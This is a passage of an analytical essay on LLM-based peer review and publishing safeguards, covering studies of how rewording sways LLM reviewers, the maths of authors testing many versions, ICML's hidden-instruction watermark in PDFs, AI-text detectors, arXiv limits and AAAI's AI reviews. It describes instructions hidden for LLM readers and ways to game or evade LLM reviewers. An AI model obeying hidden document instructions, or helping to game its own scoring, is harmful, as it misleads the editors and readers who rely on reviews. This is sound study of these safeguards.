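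LLM reviewers gave the evidence some weight. In the study by Yang and colleagues, scores for papers with serious gaps in their experiments stopped rising at about 5.0 to 5.5. But errors may affect scores less than wording does. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes a test in which researchers changed five numbers in each of 60 papers to contradict the rest of the text. More than nine in ten LLM reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet scores fell only slightly. Some LLM reviewers may have copied a number into their summary without detecting the error.

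### Whether newer models resist rewording

Newer models seem harder to sway, but not immune. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 120 ICLR 2026 papers to produce 4,080 versions. Emphasising the existing results raised scores by an average of 0.29 points, and describing the novelty more cautiously lowered them by 0.35. More sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference.

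In one part of the study, an LLM rewrote each paper, reviewed its own version, and revised the paper again using that review. The table shows how much this changed the score and the share of papers that scored 6 or more, roughly the score needed for acceptance.

| Reviewer | Score, Opus 4.8 rewriting | Share at 6 or more | Score, GPT-5.5 rewriting | Share at 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.17 | +1.7 points | −0.02 | +1.7 points |
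| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.53 | +7.5 points | +0.06 | +4.2 points |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.69 | +9.2 points | +0.22 | +5.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.38 | +20.8 points | −0.07 | −6.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.22 | +13.7 points | −0.12 | −5.1 points |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed their scores less than GPT-5 mini did, and the scores they gave fell when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, however, the share of papers that GPT-5.5 scored at 6 or more rose by about 20 percentage points. Many verdicts can change even when the average gain is small. If a fifth of the papers move from 4 to 6, the average rises by only 0.4. A longer search might have raised scores more. Yang and colleagues raised GPT-5 mini's scores by 0.91 points with up to eight rounds, though they used different papers.

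*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared confident and cautious versions of 504 ICLR papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21% of the papers, and done the reverse for 2.8%. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%. The experiment mostly measured a penalty for caution, because the cautious versions contained about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, and only two of the six reviewers scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. That penalty still gives authors a reason to leave out doubts that readers need to know about.

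By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most easily swayed of the six. Its scores on the original papers also agreed most closely with human scores, slightly better than human reviewers agreed with one another. Testing an AI reviewer on ordinary papers therefore does not show how it will perform once authors start writing to sway it.

### Twenty versions of one paper

An author could write 20 versions of a paper, all reporting the same experiments and all true in every sentence. One might open with the best result, while another stresses how the method differs from earlier ones. The author then scores each version with the model that most reviewers use and submits the one that scores highest. The science is the same in every version, so the scores differ only because of wording and chance. The submitted version is therefore the one whose score most overstates the paper's merit, which is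 a small-scale case of Goodhart's law.

Suppose a paper's science deserves a 5.0 and changes in wording shift its score along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The best of 20 random draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so submitting the best of 20 versions would yield a score of about 5.75. With 100 versions, the score would be about 6.0.

A rival paper deserves a 5.5. Its chance of scoring higher than the first paper depends on who tests different versions:

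| Who tests 20 versions | Chance that the stronger paper scores higher |
|---|---|
| Neither author | 81% |
| Only the author of the weaker paper | About 29% |
| Both authors | About 95% |

An automated reviewer's score is most informative when both authors use the reviewer to test several versions of their papers. Both papers then gain about the same amount, and lucky wording matters less than when each author writes a single version. The harm comes when one author tests more than the other, because a reader cannot tell whether a score of 5.75 reflects better science or more testing.

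Authors would put in different amounts of effort, and some papers would gain more than others. In the abstract study, more than half of the papers that the model had clearly rejected gained significantly, compared with less than 30% of borderline ones. Part of this difference may be chance, since a paper with an unluckily low score will usually score higher the next time. But if weak papers do gain more, their scores move closer to those of strong papers even when every author tests their wording.

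The model's inconsistent scoring limits the gain. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had LLMs review the same paper repeatedly, the scores of several models typically varied by about 0.5 points. An author who scores each version only once may pick one that scored well by chance, which reduces the expected gain from 0.75 to about 0.47 points. Scoring each version six times raises the expected gain to about 0.67 points.

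### Human reviewers and mixed panels

Human reviewers respond to style too. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that they rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native. In the colleagues' own experiment with six LLMs, non-native phrasing made no significant difference to any model's scores. Human reviewers may also favour well-known researchers when they can guess who wrote a paper.

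*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* argues that human biases partly cancel out across a panel, while the same rewriting strategy can raise scores from several AI models. The first claim is only partly true, because many reviewers share a bias toward prestige. The bigger difference is that an author can try 20 versions of a paper on an AI model before choosing one to submit, which isn't possible with a human panel.

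The effect is smaller when a panel mixes human and LLM reviews. If a paper gains 0.75 points from the model, the average score of a four-reviewer panel rises by about 0.19 if one reviewer copies the model's score and about 0.38 if two do. At ICLR 2026, where about 21% of reviews were fully AI-generated, the average gain would have been about 0.16 points even if all those reviews had come from the model the author tested. That would matter mainly for papers close to the acceptance threshold. Human reviewers may also dislike wording chosen to raise an LLM's score, but they cannot correct the LLM's mistake if an editor uses it to decide which papers they see.

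Pangram's analysis of ICLR 2026 found that fully AI-written papers received lower scores than human-written ones, so the advantage in *LLM-REval* may not carry over to real conferences. However, these papers may have contained weaker research, and their authors may never have tested different versions. We can therefore infer little from the low scores about a good researcher who writes a paper and then looks for the wording that an LLM scores highest.

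Investigators can count hidden instructions, but wording chosen to sway an automated reviewer looks like ordinary editing. Authors also have honest reasons to use AI feedback, which ICML offered them before its 2026 deadline, as Li, Zhang and colleagues note. The paper may not show whether its author used such feedback to correct mistakes or to find the phrasing that scored best.

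## Safeguards for publishing and peer review

Readers can rarely tell from a finished review whether its author used an LLM. The organisers of ICML 2026 therefore hid an instruction in each submission's PDF for any LLM that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. Organisers and publishers have also tried detecting AI text, checking papers' contents, limiting who can submit and how often, and using AI reviewers openly.

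### Hidden phrases at ICML

In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain that the organisers drew each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They then searched for the phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use LLMs. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the hidden text.

The random draw makes false accusations extremely unlikely. Suppose a person writes a review without help, and it happens to contain 10 of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that both of the paper's hidden phrases are among those 10 is about one in 300 million. Across 30,000 such reviews, the chance of at least one false match is about one in 10,000. The organisers calculated the same chance for the reviews they searched.

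The search flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing on behalf of papers they had submitted, and ICML desk-rejected those 497 papers. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews.

The method catches only careless reviewers, who give an LLM the whole PDF and paste in its answer without noticing the phrases. It misses those who ask an LLM what is wrong with a paper and write up the answer in their own words. Having another LLM reword the review is a less effective way to avoid detection. Rao and colleagues, who devised the method, found in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) that over 94% of marked reviews kept the mark after an LLM paraphrased them.

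In ICML's anonymous survey, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using an LLM. The survey left out reviewers ICML had already caught. Figures from Kim and colleagues imply that at least 4,220 reviewers worked under the ban, so the 506 caught through hidden phrases were at most 12% of them. Few reviewers answered the survey, but if they were typical, the hidden phrases missed most of the forbidden use.

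The penalty also made ICML's decisions less informative. At the conference's overall acceptance rate, about 130 of the 497 papers would have been accepted, so their rejection doesn't indicate their quality. Co-authors who had broken no rule also had their papers rejected, and area chairs had to replace the deleted reviews.

NeurIPS 2026 also hid instructions in papers, and some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), computer scientist Sören Auer says a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. He had at first rejected a paper after finding the hidden text, because he thought its authors had put it there. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of AI-generated reviews.

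Organisers could prevent Auer's mistake by telling reviewers that the conference inserts hidden text. NeurIPS said discussing the details would make the method less effective, but ICML's method was public for almost the whole review period and still caught 506 people. Using different phrases for each paper may matter more than secrecy. One NeurIPS reviewer found the same instruction in all four of her papers. If every paper used the same phrases, reviewers could warn one another. An ordinary phrase such as "The claims of the paper" could also appear in an honest review by chance.

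Hidden phrases in a manuscript help keep reviews independent by exposing reviewers who paste in an LLM's output, who may all repeat its mistakes. They do not expose reviewers who adopt the LLM's opinion but write the review themselves.

### Text detectors

A detector needs no planted phrases, but its error rate depends on how people write. Saha, Juneja and colleagues tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). They started with reviews from 2017 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. They had LLMs polish these reviews, expand their main points, or review the same papers from scratch. The table shows how often the two commercial detectors and the best free one classified a review as AI-written.

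| Detector | Fully AI-written | Human-written | Human-written, polished by an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98.3% | 0% | 3.1% |
| GPTZero | 95.8% | 1% | 3.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 70% | 0.2% | 4.6% |

The commercial detectors may have trained on some of the same human reviews, which would make them look more accurate than they are.

Even a small error rate matters at a large conference. Suppose LLMs wrote 15,000 of 75,000 reviews, and a detector flags 98% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It correctly flags 14,700 reviews, but also 300 of the 60,000 that people wrote. If each came from a different reviewer, the conference would falsely accuse 300 people.

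In that example, only 2% of the accusations are false. But if reviewers mostly obeyed the rules and LLMs wrote just 1,500 of the reviews, the detector would correctly flag 1,470 and wrongly flag about 370. One accusation in five would be false, so the detector's accusations become less reliable as fewer reviewers cheat.

Many conferences let reviewers polish their text with an LLM but not delegate their judgement to it. If 20,000 of the 60,000 honest reviews were polished this way, Pangram's 3.1% error rate would produce 620 false accusations from those reviews alone. Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot currently enforce such a rule. Under a complete ban, the same errors would matter less, because polishing would also break the rules.

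NeurIPS used a detector to enforce a rule about writing papers. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed authors to use AI only for copyediting and similar minor changes. The organisers divided each paper into passages of about 100 words and had Pangram classify them. NeurIPS desk-rejected 178 of the 969 submissions:

- 77 papers in which Pangram flagged at least 90% of the passages;
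- 79 in which it flagged at least 80% and there was other evidence, such as several papers by the same lone author;
- 22 in which it flagged at least half and the authors had denied using AI or had not declared it.

For another 123 papers, authors had to supply earlier drafts showing that the ideas were their own and that they had checked the AI's edits.

The organisers also ran Pangram on 159 papers from a similar conference held before ChatGPT, and none had half or more of its text flagged. A test of that size could still miss an error rate of almost 2%, which would mean up to 18 of the 969 submissions were wrongly flagged. However, other audits of Pangram put its error rate below 0.1%.

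Saha and colleagues warn against applying their 3% figure to whole papers. An author's style runs through the whole paper, so the detector's errors on different passages may be correlated, and 60 passages could provide much less evidence than 60 independent tests. The detector would almost never wrongly flag half of a long paper if its errors were independent, but correlation would make that mistake more likely.

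The NeurIPS rule requires authors to write their papers themselves, which restores some of the effort of producing one. The organisers argue that AI-written text leaves reviewers to do the checking that authors skipped. The rule also excludes authors who write with AI but check every sentence, since nobody can tell their papers from careless ones.

### Checking what a paper contains

For its 2026 conference, ICLR used detectors only to decide which papers area chairs should examine. It penalised authors only when a chair found concrete evidence of a problem, such as a false claim or a hallucinated reference. Authors also had to disclose extensive LLM use, and reviewers who posted false claims risked having their own papers rejected. This protects people from being punished solely because a detector flagged their work. Still, a wrongly flagged paper gets closer scrutiny, which is likely to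 turn up more faults in any paper.

Software can check references by looking up each title and identifier in several databases. The main danger is false alarms, because a checker that fails to find 1% of real works would flag at least one reference in about 40% of honest papers with 50 references. An editor therefore has to look at the flagged entries, as *Nature*'s journalists did, before accusing anyone.

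Checks for fabricated references may tell editors less as authors start running them before submission. Editors can treat a fabricated reference as a sign that the author did not check the AI's output, but an author who runs the checker first can replace the fabricated references and leave everything else unchecked. Removing them still helps readers who look up the sources.

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output. Examples include hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. A detection algorithm flags suspect papers, and readers can report others, according to CERN Courier (2026). After the ban, some authors can submit only peer-reviewed work, typically until they have submitted three such papers.

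In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the paper-mill researcher Anna Abalkina welcomes arXiv's ban. Reese Richardson, who studied paper mills and the trade in citations, doubts that arXiv can judge thousands of cases a year and handle the appeals. If arXiv punishes only a few authors, the rest have little reason to check their references. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that detection tools also go out of date quickly as AI improves and authors adapt.

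arXiv's ban normally applies to all of a paper's co-authors. This gives them a reason to read the paper before it goes out under their names, but it may also punish people who trusted a colleague. For collaborations with thousands of members, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration.

Machine-checked proofs provide much stronger evidence, and they already accompany nearly half of OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts. They restore the difference in difficulty that Spence described, because polishing a paper cannot get a false proof through the check. An author with a correct proof can pass, although translating it into code may take work.

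Other fields could ask for data, code and a record of how the work developed. The biologist Avasthi (2026) proposes that papers with such records pass screening quickly, while the rest wait for a closer look. Honest researchers produce most of these records anyway, and Avasthi argues that faking them convincingly for many papers is much harder. But an AI agent can write code and invent a plausible history of edits. Records held by someone other than the author, such as a hospital or an observatory, would be harder to fake. Researchers who cannot share their data, for example because it identifies patients, would need another way to qualify for quick screening.

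### Making submission cost something again

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Monthly submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026 and generated almost 9,000 support requests that month. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors were submitting many weak papers, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

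Total submissions have not yet fallen. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. Most of the increase came from October having an extra day, since submissions per day rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to judge the limit, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

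The limit allows 24 papers a year, while the researchers whom Kusumegi and colleagues studied posted about two. It therefore affects only very productive authors, and they can get around it. Avasthi points out that arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so a paper mill can have its authors take turns submitting. Four people could submit 96 papers a year this way.

A limit on the number of submissions also restricts productive authors regardless of the quality of their work. Under a limit of two a month, someone with one bad paper can still submit it, while a laboratory that finishes four good ones has to hold two back. Counting rejected papers towards the limit, as arXiv does, helps a little. If moderators accept 90% of one author's papers and 30% of another's, two submissions a month lead to an average of 1.8 posted papers for the first author and 0.6 for the second.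 But the rule also discourages authors from submitting unusual work that a moderator might reject by mistake.

A submission fee could deter bad papers more precisely, because good papers are more likely to be accepted. Suppose an acceptance is worth $1,000 to an author, and reviewers accept 70% of good papers and 15% of bad ones, as in the earlier example. A submission is then worth $700 on average for a good paper and $150 for a bad one, so a $300 fee would deter only the bad submission. If the conference refunded the fee on acceptance, the average cost would fall to $90 for a good paper and $255 for a bad one.

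AI has made papers easier to write, but it can't lower a submission fee. However, a $300 fee is a much greater burden on a student without a grant than on a paper mill, which can add it to the customer's bill. If acceptance leads to a promotion worth $5,000, submitting a bad paper with a 15% chance of acceptance has an expected value of $750, so the fee wouldn't deter submission. This is only a calculation, and it would take a trial to show how authors respond.

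Requiring authors to review takes their time instead of their money. This mainly burdens teams with no qualified reviewer and authors who are already short of time. AI has also reduced the time that reviewing takes. Of the 506 people caught at ICML, 398 had to review because of their own submissions. That does not prove that people who have to review cheat more often, because they may also have made up most of the reviewer pool.

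ICML also tried to stop authors from splitting one project into many papers. Agarwal and colleagues' announcement of the 2026 rules says that an author's submissions on related topics must cite and discuss one another, so reviewers can see how little each one adds. In serious cases of abuse, ICML can reject every paper by any of the authors involved. A group leader with ten papers could lose all ten because of one student's misconduct. This gives group leaders a strong incentive to supervise, but it is a harsh penalty for the other co-authors.

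### Deciding who may submit

In October 2025 arXiv began requiring computer science survey articles and position papers to pass peer review before it would consider them, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). The computer science section was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, and 404 Media quotes arXiv describing many as "little more than annotated bibliographies". The rule restores some of the effort needed to post one, but it shifts the screening to journals and conferences, which also have too many papers to review. Authors who want comments on these papers before peer review now have to post them elsewhere. Researchers at Stanford can use the Stanford Digital Repository, but not everyone has access to a university archive.

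Since 21 January 2026, new authors have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Previously, an email address from a recognised institution was enough. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones (2026) that the rule was mostly meant to discourage very junior, unskilled people from submitting rubbish. arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, told Data & Society that new submitters account for most of the surge. If he is right, the rule targets the right group. Even so, in September 2026, eight months after the rule took effect, arXiv received 55% more papers than the previous September, when it received about 26,000.

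Endorsement makes it harder to create many false identities, but it has the weakness Douceur identified in any system where members vouch for newcomers. A dishonest author who gets accepted and publishes enough papers can endorse others. Endorsers also aren't expected to check that a paper is correct. But arXiv can withdraw anyone's right to endorse, which gives honest members a reason to be careful.

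The rule shuts out people who know nobody in their field. Without a university colleague to ask, someone working alone has to write to strangers, who may reasonably ignore an unexpected request. In an *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher says they disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and that arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions.

Checking authors' identities directly would depend less on personal connections. NeurIPS requires every author to have an up-to-date profile on OpenReview, the site that handles its reviews, listing their publications and employers. But it uses the profiles mainly to find conflicts of interest, and a profile doesn't prove that its owner exists. A stronger check would be to email each listed author at their university and post the paper only after they all confirmed. That would have exposed many of the invented authors in the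 network Liebel and colleagues uncovered, since most of the first authors had no real university address.

Such a check would need an alternative for people without a university affiliation, such as showing an identity document once. Some researchers would still have good reasons to refuse, including those who publish under a pseudonym for their safety. The check also would not stop real people from buying authorships or agreeing to cite one another. Verifying identities establishes how many people took part, but the number acting independently can be much smaller if they work together.

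### Official AI reviews

Conferences can also provide their own labelled AI reviews, as AAAI did for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and importance in separate steps. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work, and it criticised its own draft before writing the final version. Reviewing all 22,977 papers took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper.

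The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace human reviewers. At least two people also reviewed each paper in the first round. In a follow-up survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and the senior researchers overseeing them, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have noticed.

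Only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior researchers said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. That could mean the AI reviews rarely mattered or that people were too reluctant to change their minds. The respondents were volunteers, and every paper received an AI review, so the pilot cannot show whether the reviews improved AAAI's decisions. Biswas and colleagues also inserted errors into published papers and found that their system caught more of them than an LLM with a simple instruction did. This test is better evidence of the system's technical ability, because the researchers knew which errors they had inserted.

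Labelling AI reviews helps an area chair judge how much independent evidence they have, since three AI reviews may provide only as much as about 1.6 independent ones. But labels won't reveal when human reviewers have secretly used an LLM. Conferences can also protect independence by showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own.

Leaving scores out of AI reviews also makes the system harder to game, since an author testing 20 versions of a paper has no number to maximise. But one system reviewing every paper will repeat its mistakes across the whole conference. AAAI's system misread some equations and tables, which probably affected mathematical papers more than others. A randomised trial could give official AI reviews to half the papers and have a separate panel judge whether the decisions were sound, without knowing which papers had received AI reviews.

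### Rewarding something other than counts

Even if these safeguards work, authors will still gain from more papers and citations. Submissions to *Organization Science* suggested that such rewards encourage authors to write with AI.

Reducing the reward for a paper can restore the cost condition without making papers harder to write. In the earlier example, AI cut the effort of writing a careful paper to 1 unit for a good researcher and 2 for a weak one. Both write the paper if the reward is worth 10 units of effort, but only the good researcher does if it is worth 1.5. Universities cannot set rewards this precisely, and if they reward papers too little, researchers may avoid projects that take years.

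Editors and publishers began drafting the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment in 2012. It urges institutions to judge research on its merits instead of by the journal that published it. Many organisations have signed the declaration, but most of the promotion policies that Lim and colleagues examined mentioned citation-based measures.

Committees keep using counts partly because reading takes time. Reading three papers by each of 200 applicants would take 300 hours at half an hour a paper. Shortlisting 20 applicants would cut this to 30 hours, but the committee would still need a way to choose the 20.

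A committee that needs citation counts to make a shortlist can at least take them from Scopus, where they are harder to inflate than on Google Scholar. This would disadvantage honest researchers whose work appears in places Scopus does not cover. But dropping counts altogether could make committees rely more on the prestige of candidates' universities and supervisors, which would hurt talented people without connections.

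Universities could test the alternatives much as NeurIPS tested its reviewers. Two committees could each draw up a shortlist from the same applicants, with only one committee seeing citation counts. A third group could then read the work of everyone on either list without knowing which committee had chosen whom.
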